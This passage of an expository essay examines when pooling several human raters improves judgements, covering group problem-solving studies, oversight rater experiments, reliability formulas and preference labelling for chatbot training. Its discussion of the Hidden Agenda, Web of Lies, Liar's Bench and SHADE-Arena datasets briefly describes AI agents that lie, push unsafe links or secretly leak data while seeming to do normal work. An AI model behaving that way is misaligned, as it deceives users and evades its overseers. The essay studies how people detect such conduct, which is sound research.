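Results from one kind of puzzle may not apply to another. In *The Task Space*, Hu, Whiting and colleagues (2026) therefore compared groups with individuals on 20 tasks from a collection of 102 used in published research. Each task had three levels of complexity, and the 1,231 participants worked alone, in groups of three or in groups of six. This gave 120 comparisons between groups and individuals, one for each combination of task, complexity and group size.

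Groups did better than a randomly chosen individual in 93% of these combinations, but better than the best individual from a set of the same size in only 26%. Their performance ranged from three times worse than the best individual to 60% better. The wording suggests that the researchers picked the best individual after the task. If so, the comparison is a hard test for groups, because the highest of six scores is partly luck.

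Complexity had no consistent effect. In room assignment, the advantage of groups over a random individual grew as the puzzles became more complex, as in the earlier study. In Whac-a-Mole, a game in which players hit targets as they pop up, greater complexity made groups do worse relative to both a random individual and the best individual. The effect also varied across the other tasks. So "use groups for complex tasks" is not a safe general rule, even though it held for room assignment, the task that provides the most support for it.

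Other features of a task were better predictors of how groups would do. Online workers rated all 102 tasks on questions such as whether the task has a correct answer and whether it helps to divide up the work. Hu and colleagues trained a statistical model on these ratings for 15 of 20 tasks, then used it to predict how groups would do on the other five. Its typical error was about a quarter smaller than that of a model using traditional categories of task, which did no better than a model that ignored the task.

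The best predictor that groups would do well was whether an answer could be shown to be correct, followed by whether the task needed creative ideas. Being able to divide the task into parts also helped, but much less, and groups did worse when it was uncertain whether a solution would work. This agrees with the four-step example, in which recognising right steps added far more than voting on each step separately.

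Groups beat the best individual at making English words from given letters but not at writing advertisements, though both tasks call for creativity. Anyone can check whether a word is real, so each member can add words to the list without much discussion. Groups writing advertisements got caught up in debating which ones were appealing. Groups also did very well at unscrambling words, but their advantage on moral reasoning questions was among the smallest.

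Some of the groups' success on creative tasks came from having more people. When asked for ways to categorise food, groups had about 1.6 times as many ideas as the best individual. But three or six people working separately might well produce more distinct ideas in total than a group of the same size, as earlier research on brainstorming found. A developer who wants a long list of possible flaws in an AI output may therefore do better to ask several raters separately and merge their lists.

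The ranking of features is still tentative. Hu and colleagues used different tasks rather than varying one feature while holding the others fixed, and 15 tasks is a small number for separating the effects of two dozen features that often occur together. A better test would give groups the same problem with and without an easy way to check a proposed answer.

### Splitting an estimate into parts

Federico Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues came closer to a direct test of working in parts. Their paper, *Collective problem decomposition drives the wisdom of deliberative crowds*, appeared as a preprint in 2025, and the work was published in *Nature Communications* in 2026. They asked people to estimate numbers that few would know exactly. A group estimating the height of the Eiffel Tower, for example, could average its members' guesses, or it could compare the tower to an ordinary building, estimate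 the number of storeys and the height of each, and multiply. The researchers call the second method Collective Fermi Estimation, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who was known for such estimates.

According to ScienceAlert, the three experiments involved 900 people. In the first, groups of four discussed the questions in chatrooms without any instructions on method. Groups that broke a question into parts were more accurate than groups that mainly exchanged guesses, but more capable groups may have chosen the better method. In the second experiment, the researchers told some groups to share and combine their guesses and others to break the question down. The groups told to break it down were more accurate, so the method itself seems to help.

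The effect was fairly small, at 0.26 standard deviations according to Stafford's *The wisdom of deliberative crowds*, which discusses the preprint. The experiment had 240 participants but only 30 groups for each method, which Stafford considers too few for a well-powered study.

In the third experiment, everyone used the Fermi method, either alone or in a group. People working alone improved, but even the average of their estimates was less accurate than the groups' answers. This is the most relevant result for a developer choosing between a panel and a discussion, because it compares the two directly using the same method. It suggests that group members improve each other's choice of parts, or estimates of those parts, in a way that averaging afterwards cannot.

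Demonstrability may matter here too. Nobody in the chatroom could prove the final number, but a member could show that multiplying the number of storeys by the height of each is a sensible approach, or that a storey is not ten metres high. The researchers tested only numerical estimates, so it is uncertain whether the method would help people judge the safety of an AI agent's plan.

### What carries over to panels

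Nearly all of this evidence is about interacting groups, whose members can adopt better solutions from one another. Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, treats this kind of problem-solving as separate from the wisdom of crowds. A panel of raters who work separately can get the benefits described by the jury theorem, but not those that come from recognizing someone else's better answer.

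Checking an AI output also differs from solving a puzzle because the AI has already supplied an answer. If raters could recognise a right answer on sight, one would be enough. But a flaw is often hard to find, even if it may be easy to recognise once someone points it out. Suppose each rater independently has a 20% chance of noticing the inspection fee that the model counted twice in the steel bridge example. A majority vote of three rejects the calculation only 10% of the time, half as often as a single rater would. If the three talk, and anyone who notices the mistake can show it to the others, they catch it 49% of the time.

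Discussion can find flaws that no rater would report alone. One rater may remember the fee from the third step and another may see it in the seventh, without either realising that it appears twice. *Deliberation and the wisdom of crowds*, a theoretical study of voting before and after discussion, calls this evidential complementarity and describes three failures of voting. Voting neglects this complementarity, gives a rater with strong evidence no more weight than one with weak evidence, and counts the same piece of evidence again for every voter who has seen it. Discussion can reduce all three failures, but the study also identifies four exceptions in which it makes the majority less accurate, always because widely shared evidence counts for even more.

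How much raters would gain from discussing an item probably depends on whether one of them can prove the answer to the others. A rater can demonstrate an arithmetic mistake or show that a quotation doesn't appear in the cited source. But raters who read the same transcript may disagree about whether an agent deliberately misled its user, and neither side may be able to prove its case. Such items are more like the moral reasoning task, on which groups had little advantage, than like unscrambling words.

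A developer can also combine the two arrangements by having several small groups discuss an item separately and then pooling their answers. For numerical estimates, ScienceAlert reports that averaging the answers of small groups has consistently worked better than averaging the independent guesses of much larger crowds. Each group benefits from discussion, and one that goes wrong can't mislead the others. But with three groups of three, nine people have to spend time discussing a single item.

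In the studies described earlier, the people rating AI outputs worked separately, so the 86% in the four-step example is the wrong benchmark for those studies. Their setup was much closer to a vote on whole items, like the one that reached only 23%.

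## What pooling gained in studies of oversight raters

In three studies from 2025 and 2026, several people rated the same items without conferring, on work close to real AI oversight, so the results show how much pooling ratings gains over using one rater. Pooling added five to seven percentage points overall in each study. But it added about ten points on some tasks and nothing on others, including several of the tasks that matter most for safety.

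### Fact-checking Gemini's sentences

The fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues is the simplest of the three. Their raters came from Prolific, an online service for recruiting research participants, and had only a short tutorial and quiz beforehand. After the researchers discarded surplus work by the fastest raters, the 1,918 sentences averaged 5.5 ratings each. Single ratings matched the reference answer 75.1% of the time, while the most common rating for each sentence matched it 80.6% of the time, with ties counted as "inaccurate".

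An appendix to the same paper gives 84.7% for what seems to be the same vote, which would make the gain 9.6 points instead of 5.5. Different handling of ties could account for some of the discrepancy, but the paper doesn't explain it.

Either way, the extra ratings took a lot of time for what they gained. On the lower figure, 4.5 extra ratings per sentence produced about 106 more correct verdicts, or one for every 82 extra ratings. The raters averaged 25 sentences an hour, so each additional correct verdict took more than three hours of work. On the higher figure, it took just under two hours.

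Practice raised accuracy about as much as pooling did. When the researchers later returned to the same pool of people, who had done more fact-checking by then, single ratings were right 82.7% of the time. That is higher than the main figure for the earlier panels, but two points lower than the figure in the appendix. Panels of practised raters reached 85.8%, with an average of 3.6 ratings per sentence. Offering a bonus had less effect. In another experiment, the researchers offered to double the hourly pay of raters who got at least 80% right. On 280 difficult sentences, accuracy was 68.9% with the bonus and 67.3% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

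Three specially trained raters voted on each reference answer, so a mistake that they shared with the untrained raters counted as correct.

### Seventeen more datasets

Xu and colleagues covered a wider range of tasks. Their 420 raters also came from Prolific, from a group with experience evaluating AI systems, and didn't need expertise in the questions' subjects. They could search the web and use AI tools but couldn't rely on AI alone. Each item received three to five responses, and the researchers used at most three. On the 952 items in the main comparison, single raters were right 43.5% of the time and majority votes 49.9%.

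The raters took about three minutes per item and earned £15 an hour, so each judgement cost roughly 74p. Two extra judgements on each of the 952 items produced about 61 more correct answers, so each additional correct answer cost around £23.

In six of the nine datasets, raters answered questions themselves. SimpleQA Verified and FACTS Search have factual questions, and those in FACTS Search often need several searches. QuALITY has questions about long stories, BIG-Bench has reasoning puzzles, and GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam have expert-level academic questions. In the other three datasets, raters read a transcript and said whether the AI assistant's behaviour was suspicious. The assistants in Hidden Agenda posed as tutors while trying to get users to do something unsafe, such as clicking a suspicious link. Those in Web of Lies argued for false answers, and the agents in SHADE-Arena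 had a harmful side task to do secretly alongside their normal work.

Shi and colleagues chose eight datasets for their relevance to safety and collected three unassisted ratings per item. Again, some of the tasks were questions. In CulturalBench, raters judged whether each of four answers to a question about a culture was true. The Diff-Aware questions draw on legislation and medical sources and are about when people from different groups should be treated differently. BBEH-Safety consists of difficult reasoning problems.

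The other tasks were closer to oversight. For SafeAgent, raters decided whether a household robot should carry out a task or refuse it. For Liar's Bench, they judged whether an AI assistant's last message was deceptive. For Attune, they chose the better of two chatbot replies, and the reference answer was the choice of the person in the original conversation.

The table lists every dataset from the three studies, starting with the one single raters found easiest. "Answering" means raters answered a question themselves, and "judging" means they assessed an AI system's output or conduct.

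| Dataset | Study | Task and answer format | Items | Single rater | Panel | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeAgent | Shi and colleagues | Judging, two options | 511 | 82.9% | 84.7% | +1.8 |
| SimpleQA Verified | Xu and colleagues | Answering, free text | 180 | 79.8% | 81.7% | +1.9 |
| Hidden Agenda | Xu and colleagues | Judging, two options | 60 | 77.8% | 83.3% | +5.5 |
| Gemini sentences | Jain and colleagues | Judging, reduced to two options | 1,918 | 75.1% | 80.6% | +5.5 |
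| Web of Lies | Xu and colleagues | Judging, two options | 60 | 73.3% | 73.3% | 0.0 |
| FACTS | Shi and colleagues | Answering, free text | 240 | 71.2% | 80.4% | +9.2 |
| CulturalBench | Shi and colleagues | Answering, four true-or-false parts | 1,227 | 60.2% | 71.0% | +10.8 |
| FACTS Search | Xu and colleagues | Answering, free text | 180 | 58.5% | 69.4% | +10.9 |
| SHADE-Arena | Shi and colleagues | Judging, two options | 106 | 56.0% | 61.0% | +5.0 |
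| QuALITY | Xu and colleagues | Answering, multiple choice | 180 | 51.5% | 61.1% | +9.6 |
| Attune | Shi and colleagues | Judging, two options | 412 | 47.0% | 46.1% | −0.9 |
| Liar's Bench | Shi and colleagues | Judging, two options | 371 | 45.8% | 46.9% | +1.1 |
| SHADE-Arena | Xu and colleagues | Judging, two options | 64 | 43.8% | 42.2% | −1.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | Xu and colleagues | Answering, multiple choice | 88 | 38.3% | 44.3% | +6.0 |
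| Diff-Aware | Shi and colleagues | Answering, fixed options | 58 | 37.9% | 37.9% | 0.0 |
| BBEH-Safety | Shi and colleagues | Answering, free text | 238 | 35.7% | 39.9% | +4.2 |
| BIG-Bench | Xu and colleagues | Answering, mixed | 232 | 24.0% | 29.7% | +5.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Xu and colleagues | Answering, mixed | 88 | 9.5% | 12.5% | +3.0 |

Across the eight datasets in Shi and colleagues, weighted by size, single raters were correct 58.9% of the time and panels 64.6%. About three quarters of the additional correct answers came from CulturalBench. Without that dataset, pooling added only 2.4 percentage points.

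### Did pooling help only on hard tasks?

Average gains in the table were largest on datasets of middling difficulty, judged by how often single raters were right, so the table doesn't support the idea that panels are useful only on hard tasks. The average gain was 9.1 points on the four datasets where single raters were right 50% to 70% of the time, compared with 4.0 points on the six above that range and 2.2 points on the eight below it. Across all 18 rows, the correlation between individual accuracy and gain is only about 0.1.

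Average accuracy can be a misleading guide to how much pooling helps. On SimpleQA Verified, average accuracy was 79.8%, close to the level at which the formula predicts the largest gain on yes-or-no items. But the actual gain was 1.9 points, perhaps because most questions were either easy for nearly everyone or hard for nearly everyone.

Pooling also didn't help much more on questions that were hard for an AI system. Xu and colleagues found that single raters got 28.4% right and panels 35.2% on the 122 test items where their AI model, GPT-5-mini, was least confident. That is a gain of 6.8 points, compared with 6.4 on the full set. Jain and colleagues found a larger gain on the 280 sentences about which their AI fact-checker was least sure, 9.4 points (from 75.1% to 84.5%) compared with 5.5 on the full set. But the raters of those 280 sentences could see evidence that the AI had collected,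 and many had done the task before, so the two gains aren't cleanly comparable.

The evidence fits the idea better if "hard" means having several parts. A typical FACTS question asks who won the presidential election in the year a certain politician was born, which takes two searches. CulturalBench requires four separate true-or-false judgements. Pooling added between 9 and 11 points on these datasets, and the FACTS gain appeared in two studies with different raters. However, raters can also make many different errors on such questions, and varied errors make voting more effective whether or not a question has several parts. Sorting the FACTS questions by the number of searches they need and comparing the gains would be a first step towards separating the two explanations.

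### Answering questions and judging AI systems

Pooling added 6.1 points on average in the ten datasets where raters answered a question, but only 2.1 points in the eight where they judged an AI system's output or conduct. This is discouraging for scalable oversight, because developers mostly need raters to judge AI systems.

The answer format probably explains much of the difference. Every judging task had two verdicts, while nearly all of the questions allowed several wrong answers. With two options, three independent raters can gain at most 9.6 points, whatever the mix of easy and hard items. The gains of 10.8 points on CulturalBench and 10.9 on FACTS Search exceed that limit, so they must have come partly from wrong answers splitting the vote.

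Low accuracy was the main reason panels failed on Attune, Liar's Bench and SHADE-Arena in the study by Xu and colleagues. Single raters were right less than half the time on all three tasks. With two options, the majority formula predicts a loss of one to three points at those accuracies. The actual changes were −0.9, +1.1 and −1.6 points.

Two of the studies used SHADE-Arena, so different raters can be compared on the same kind of transcript. In the earlier study, single raters were right 43.8% of the time, and voting lowered accuracy slightly. In the later one, Shi and colleagues found that single raters were right 56.0% of the time, and voting raised accuracy by five points. The jury theorem predicts that voting will lower accuracy when single raters are right less than half the time and raise it when they are right more than half the time. However, one study had 64 items and the other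 about 100, so the match could be a coincidence.

Single raters did well on SafeAgent and Web of Lies, so low accuracy can't explain why pooling added only 1.8 points on SafeAgent and nothing on Web of Lies. If the raters had been independent, pooling would have added about nine points on each, so they probably made many of the same mistakes.

It is therefore unclear whether judging an AI system in itself makes pooling less useful. A better experiment would give one group of raters factual questions to answer, and another group an AI system's answers to the same questions to mark as right or wrong. This would keep the subject matter the same and let the researchers vary the number of answer options separately.

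### What counted as deception

The scores on the deception tasks also depend on some questionable reference answers. For SHADE-Arena, Xu and colleagues counted a transcript as deceptive if the agent completed both its normal task and its secret one, and as clean if it completed only the normal task. An agent that tried to leak private data and failed would therefore count as clean, and a rater who noticed the attempt would be marked wrong. Shi and colleagues found an apparent case of this when they reread a transcript on which they had thought an AI assistant misled the raters. They found that the agent had taken the data, as the assistant said.

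If more such cases exist, a panel that is better at noticing suspicious behaviour could score worse than a single rater. The recorded loss of 1.6 points is one transcript out of 64, so changing a few doubtful labels could turn it into a gain.

The other two deception datasets have different problems. Xu and colleagues included a deceptive transcript from Web of Lies only if the assistant had talked the original user out of a correct answer or made the user much less confident in it. The raters therefore saw only lies that had already worked on someone. For Hidden Agenda, the researchers made the clean transcripts by taking the start of a real conversation and having another AI model write the rest. Raters may have picked up on differences in style as well as deception, which would make the task easier than real monitoring.

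Raters also seem to have trusted the agents in SHADE-Arena too much. Of the 106 transcripts that Xu and colleagues selected, 71 counted as deceptive, so a person who called every transcript suspicious would have been right 67% of the time. Neither single raters nor panels reached 67% in either study. If each rater misses more than half of the deceptive transcripts, a majority vote misses even more of them. It could also raise fewer false alarms, which might matter more in real monitoring, where most transcripts are clean.

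### Panels of different sizes

Shi and colleagues describe an easy mistake to make when comparing raters who had help from an AI assistant with raters who had none. Some of their older ratings had no label for assistance, and their software counted all of these as unassisted. On FACTS, this gave the unassisted panels 7.26 responses per question and the assisted panels about 3.15. The unassisted panels then looked better only because more people were voting, which reversed the apparent effect of assistance.

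This kind of error can be large. Suppose the raters in two groups are each independently right on 70% of yes-or-no items. If one group is split into panels of three and the other into panels of seven, the panels will be right 78.4% and 87.4% of the time, respectively. A researcher who overlooked the difference in panel size would attribute the nine-point gap to some other difference between the groups.

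The same study had a second, less obvious imbalance. On CulturalBench, the software accepted answers only in a strict format, such as a number and a colon followed by "TRUE". Unassisted raters typed their answers freely, and the software silently dropped 25.8% of their responses. It dropped only 0.08% of responses from one of the assisted interfaces, which controlled what raters could enter. This shrank the unassisted panels to an average of about 2.2 people, barely enough for a vote to help. Before the researchers corrected the problem, the lost responses accounted for most of the apparent benefit of that form of assistance.

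Differences in panel size also complicate comparisons between studies. Jain and colleagues found a gain of 5.5 points, the same as on Hidden Agenda, but they used larger panels, with 5.5 ratings per sentence. For this reason, they warn against comparing the majority votes from their own first and last rounds. Researchers can avoid the problem by drawing the same number of ratings at random for every item and repeating the draw many times.

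### How much could be chance

None of the three studies gives a margin of error for the gain from pooling, but we can estimate one. On a yes-or-no item, a majority vote of three raters scores differently from the raters' average only if they disagree. The vote then scores a third of an item higher than the average if two raters are right, and a third lower if only one is. If the raters disagree on half of the items, the 95% margin of error is about six percentage points either way for a dataset of 60 items and about two for one of 500.

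The true effect of pooling could easily be the same on Hidden Agenda, where the gain was 5.5 points, as on Web of Lies, where there was no gain. The 1.8-point gain on SafeAgent is barely distinguishable from zero. But the gains of 9 to 11 points on FACTS, CulturalBench and QuALITY are very unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of items.

This estimate doesn't account for the choice of raters, which matters when there are few of them. Only 11 people rated SafeAgent items without assistance, judging about 175 each on average, and only 13 did so for Diff-Aware. A different 11 people might have given quite different results, however many robot tasks the researchers included.

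The GPQA result needs further caution because the correct answer was always the first option. Xu and colleagues think this made little difference, but anyone who tended to pick the first option would have scored well. Their raters could also consult AI tools, and three raters who asked the same chatbot would not be giving independent opinions.

All of these raters were lay people, and Xu and colleagues note that experts might have produced different results, especially on the academic questions.

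### Five practised readers

A small study of AI-written text shows how well a panel can do when its members are good at the task. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked people to decide whether articles were written by a human or an AI system. They took 150 articles from American newspapers and magazines and had AI models write another 150 with the same titles and subtitles. In two of the five batches, the models also disguised the AI-written articles by paraphrasing them or making them sound more human.

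Nine readers judged the first batch of 60 articles. Four of them rarely or never used AI systems for writing, and they did little better than guessing. They identified 56.7% of the AI-written articles but also wrongly flagged about 52% of the human-written ones. The other five often used AI systems for writing or editing. They identified 92.7% of the AI-written articles and wrongly flagged about 3% of the human-written ones. They had no training in detection, and the researchers never told them which articles they had got wrong.

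Those five then read all 300 articles. Individually, they averaged about 90.7% accuracy (28 errors), and the best of them reached 96% (12 errors). Their majority vote was wrong on only one article.

This was a yes-or-no judgement about AI outputs, like the tasks on which panels did poorly in the other studies, but these readers were very accurate and rarely made the same mistakes. If their errors had been completely independent, the vote would have got one or two articles wrong on average.

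The panel also made up for one reader's errors. This reader did well on the first three batches but missed 25 of the 30 articles by OpenAI's o1-pro and all 30 of the same model's disguised articles. Russell and colleagues found that this reader had relied too much on signs of informality. A developer who had hired only this reader because of the early results would have missed almost all of the newer model's articles. The other four readers usually recognised them, so the panel missed only one of the 60.

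Adding more unpractised readers would have been a poor substitute for using practised ones. The four unpractised readers in the study were right about 52% of the time overall. A majority vote of 101 independent readers with that accuracy would be right only about 69% of the time, whereas one practised reader was right about 95% of the time on the same articles. Confidence was also a poor guide to skill. On a scale from 1 to 5, the unpractised readers rated their confidence at 4.03 on average, not far below the practised readers' 4.39.

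The study is too small to show how often such a panel would succeed. Russell and colleagues found one excellent reader first and then recruited four more with similar backgrounds. All of the texts were short non-fiction articles by models from 2024, and readers who know the habits of those models might do worse with newer ones. The readers were also expensive for online rating, at $2 each per article, or $10 for a panel verdict. Because pooling five people who can do the task is worth far more than pooling a hundred who can't, a developer would first test a few candidates on items with known answers.

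## Pooling preferences when there is no answer key

Russell and colleagues could score their readers because they knew which articles an AI system had written. Much of the data used to train chatbots has no such answer key. A rater reads two replies and says which is better, and there may be no fact that settles the matter. Researchers can still report an "accuracy" by using someone else's judgement as the reference answer, such as an expert's opinion, a majority vote or, as in Attune, the choice of the person who had the conversation. This accuracy measures agreement between people, so a low figure may mean that the raters were careless or only that they had different preferences.

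### What a split vote can mean

Suppose three raters compare two replies and split two to one. The dissenting rater may have misread a reply and would choose differently on another day. Asking more people reduces the effect of this noise. The replies may instead be about equally good, so that each rater's choice is nearly random, and an average near the middle correctly describes a close call. Or the raters may want different things from a chatbot, and each would make the same choice again. In that case, an average near the middle describes a preference that nobody holds, and a majority vote records only the larger group's preference.

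*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looked for such differences in two collections of human comparisons between chatbot replies. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of replies with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five. The paper counted preferences as diverging if raters disagreed about which reply was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference. This was true of 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In one example, a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and one reply was 356 words long and the other 53.

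The researchers read samples of these pairs and attributed 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% of those in HelpSteer2 at least partly to length. They attributed only 14% and 24%, respectively, to errors in the replies. They conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste, but they inferred the causes from the replies, and a rater can also choose carelessly between a long reply and a short one. To separate taste from noise, they would need to know whether each rater would make the same choice again.

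Disagreement in older data on summaries looks more like noise. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) describes a 2020 dataset in which people chose the better of two summaries of an online post. Raters agreed 72% of the time, and using the most common answer of three raters increased agreement to 77%. The extra raters wouldn't have helped if all the disagreement had come from pairs that divide people evenly. When the project's own researchers discussed the comparisons, their agreement rose to about 95%, which would be surprising if they had wanted different things, though some may have given in to the others. Both findings could be right, because a summary has a fairly definite purpose, while the best answer to a question about a gift depends more on taste.

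### Reliability in place of accuracy

Without an answer key, a developer can still ask whether another set of raters would give similar scores. The reliability of single ratings, *r*, is the correlation to expect between two raters who score the same items. It is 1 if they always agree and 0 if their scores are unrelated. The Spearman–Brown formula, from 1910, gives the reliability of an average of *k* raters:

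reliability of the average = *kr* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

Ratings vary partly because items differ and partly because raters do, and *r* is the share of the variation that comes from the items. Averaging the ratings of *k* independent raters divides the variation from raters by *k* and leaves the variation from items unchanged.

*PainterBench* (2026), a test in which AI models make drawings and people rate them, uses the formula to decide how many ratings to collect. In an earlier collection of human drawings, single ratings of creativity had a reliability of 0.39. With eight ratings per drawing, the reliability of the average is (8 × 0.39) / (1 + 7 × 0.39) = 0.84. The table applies the formula to three values of *r*, and its last column uses *PainterBench*'s target for its own ratings.

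| Reliability of one rater | Average of 3 | Average of 5 | Average of 10 | Raters needed for 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 9 |
| 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 5 |
| 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 3 |

The agreement levels in the top and middle rows are close to those Zhang and colleagues report for MultiPref and HelpSteer2, respectively. Three raters are therefore too few to give a dependable score on either dataset.

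Wong and Paritosh (2022), in *k-Rater Reliability*, tested the formula by having people score the similarity of 353 word pairs, then collecting a second set of ratings. Between the two rounds, single ratings had a reliability of 0.574 and averages of 13 ratings had a reliability of 0.940, close to the 0.946 that the formula predicts. The formula works only for averages, and Wong and Paritosh knew of no equivalent for majority votes on yes-or-no questions.

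*Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) shows the same effect in a study of how far chatbots adjust what they say to match a user's beliefs. AI judges estimated how strongly each reply supported a claim, and the researchers compared these estimates with 673 human ratings of 147 replies. Single human ratings had a correlation of 0.54 with the AI judges' consensus, compared with 0.74 for the mean human rating of each reply and 0.77 for the median.

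Averaging out random noise in the ratings would produce almost exactly this increase. If single ratings have a reliability of 0.40, averaging the 4.6 ratings per reply should raise a correlation from 0.54 to 0.74. The same reliability implies a correlation of about 0.53 between one person's ratings and the average of the others, and Botas and colleagues found 0.51. The people and the AI judges could still misread a carefully hedged reply in the same way, and their agreement would then count as success.

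*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) has results that are harder to interpret. The benchmark tests whether chatbots help people keep control of their own decisions, for example by encouraging them to learn. The researchers had 468 people rate 900 replies, with about five ratings per reply, and measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. An AI judge's agreement with the average human rating was 0.583, while one person's agreement with the average of the others was only 0.320. The AI judge's scores hardly changed when the researchers reworded or reordered its instructions. The people may have been less consistent, or they may have had different ideas about what respects a user's agency, and it is impossible to tell which because each person rated a given reply only once.

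The Spearman–Brown formula doesn't show this kind of disagreement either, because it treats every difference between raters as error. If 60% of people want short replies and 40% want long ones, the average of 1,000 raters will be extremely reliable but still hide the division. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) gives an example from mental health, in which one expert gave 92% of 360 AI responses a score of 2 for how well they set boundaries, while another expert's scores ranged from 3 to 5. The experts had different standards for what counts as adequate. A rater who marks everything down does little harm if the same people rate every response, because all the averages fall together. But if different people rate different responses, a low average may only mean that the strict expert was on the panel.

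### Several labels on one item, or one label on several

A developer who can pay for 3,000 ratings can collect three on each of 1,000 pairs or one on each of 3,000. The second option can be reasonable even if single ratings are unreliable, because a reward model learns from all the pairs together and so averages out much of the random noise.

Suppose that replies that give the answer before the explanation are better, and that raters independently choose them 70% of the time. With one label on each of 3,000 pairs, about 2,100 labels favour these replies, and chance would rarely shift that count by more than 50. If the same number of labels is used for majority votes of three on 1,000 pairs, about 784 of the votes favour them. Both datasets show the preference clearly, but the first covers three times as many situations.

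Systematic bias doesn't average out. If raters choose the longer of two equally good replies 60% of the time, a reward model will learn to favour length, and more data will only reinforce this. Majority voting makes the bias stronger, because the majority of three such raters favours the longer reply 64.8% of the time, and the majority of five favours it 68.3% of the time. Adding raters from the same pool won't fix this, so the developer has to change the instructions or correct for length, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends for evaluation.

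*Get Another Label?* (Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis, 2008) is an early study of whether to spend a labelling budget on more labels for the same examples or on new examples. The researchers took 12 datasets with known answers, added random errors to the labels, and trained simple prediction programs on the result. On a mushroom dataset, more labels for the same examples worked better when labels were right 60% of the time and there were 100 examples to start from. New examples worked better when labels were right 80% of the time and there were 50 examples to start from. Repeated labelling also became more attractive as the cost of a new example rose relative to the cost of a label.

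Sheng and colleagues also found that developers shouldn't choose items for relabeling only by how evenly their labels are split. An item with 600 votes against 400 still looks split, although the majority is almost certainly right when raters make independent mistakes. An item whose first three labels were all wrong looks settled and never gets another. A method that combined uncertainty about the labels with uncertainty in the trained program's predictions did much better. When labels were right 60% of the time, it reached an average accuracy of 79.5%, compared with 73.7% for spreading the extra labels evenly. But the simulated errors were independent and equally likely on every item, unlike real errors.

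Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, proved more generally that with a fixed budget and an unlimited supply of items, it is better to label many examples once than fewer examples several times, provided the raters are better than a certain threshold. This fits chatbot training well, because a chatbot can produce new pairs of replies for almost nothing, while a human comparison costs between $0.10 and $0.70 according to *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025). Collecting one rating per pair also seems to be common practice. *ResponseRank* (2025) kept only one of MultiPref's four ratings per pair when training reward models, "to simulate typical RLHF data collection".

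However, more pairs are useful only if the labels are good enough. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that adding 12 million unchecked comparisons to a smaller set barely improved its reward model. About 290,000 checked comparisons were enough to beat the best earlier open reward model, which was almost nine times as large. Fewer than 20 trained people did some of the checking, and software did the rest. This is a good argument for careful labelling, but it doesn't show that each pair needs several raters.

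The choice of pairs to label also matters. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) found that labeling close calls improved a chatbot more than labeling pairs with an obvious winner. But those experiments used a program in place of human raters, and people disagree most about close calls.

In an experiment using real disagreement, Gooding and Mansoor trained four reward models on 2,000 summary comparisons each. For three of the models, they chose pairs with high agreement, low agreement or a balanced range of agreement, and for the fourth they did not select pairs by agreement. The model trained on the balanced range was the most accurate on 1,267 new comparisons, and the one trained on low agreement was clearly the worst. The high-agreement model was best at recognising summaries that matched their source, but the balanced one was best at judging coherence and whether a summary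 included the important content. A developer who discards all split pairs as noise may therefore be left with pairs that teach only the easier distinctions. I wouldn't rely on the exact ranking, because this was one task with small training sets.

### Keeping the split

Zhang and colleagues also found that reward models scored one reply above the other by about as much when raters had disagreed as when they had agreed. Training on majority labels made a model more decisive in general. On MultiPref pairs where raters agreed, a model trained on majority labels gave the reply it scored higher a 79% chance of winning on average, compared with 67% for a model trained on every individual label. The researchers then trained models to predict a range of scores for each reply instead of a single score. These were better at telling divisive pairs from agreed ones, by 0.16 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing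 and 1 is perfect.

Comparing two finished AI systems may take far more ratings per item than training one. *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) found that adding raters per item usually made such comparisons more repeatable than adding items did, and that about 1,000 ratings in total could be enough with more than ten per item. A follow-up, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026), accounted for each rater bringing the same leanings to many items. On a set of social media comments, this raised the number of ratings needed for one comparison from 500 to 2,500.

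In the follow-up, the best number of raters per item ranged from 1 to 100. For conversations rated for safety, it was 40 or more on nearly every measure. For the comments, a single rater was often best, especially when the researchers compared only the most common label. The usual three to five raters were seldom best on either dataset.

### Three jobs a rater can have

Whether a split vote is a problem also depends on the raters' role, and Coyne distinguishes three. In the extension role, raters apply the designers' own standards to cases the designers have no time to judge. In the evidence role, they help establish a fact about the world or about what a community thinks. In the authority role, they decide how the system should behave on behalf of the wider population, and their decision counts even if the designers disagree.

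Rating one chatbot reply can involve all three. When the town council asks about its steel bridge, a rater might judge whether the reply follows the company's rules on engineering advice (extension), whether its cost estimate is right (evidence), and whether a chatbot should recommend demolishing a local landmark (authority).

Each role needs a different panel. For extension, the developer wants raters who reproduce the designers' verdicts. The developer can test them on items the designers have labelled and treat disagreement as noise. If the question is about a fact in the world, expertise matters and the jury theorem may justify a majority vote. If the question is what a community thinks, the percentage on each side is the answer, and estimating it to within ten points takes about 100 randomly chosen people. Authority also requires a random or representative group. High agreement doesn't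 show that such a panel is good, because the population may be divided, and whether the majority should get its way is a question of fairness.

Sturgeon and colleagues tended to side with the AI judge when they inspected its disagreements with people. That is a reasonable way to check a rater whose job is to apply the researchers' scoring rules, but a poor way to find out what the public thinks respects its agency. Coyne recommends splitting what raters judge into separate dimensions and choosing a role for each. This seems right to me, since no single number of raters could suit all three questions about the bridge.

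### Answers that are not preferences

All three roles assume that a rating expresses a judgement the rater actually holds. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that many ratings don't. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions they have no opinion on, and often form a preference on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind.

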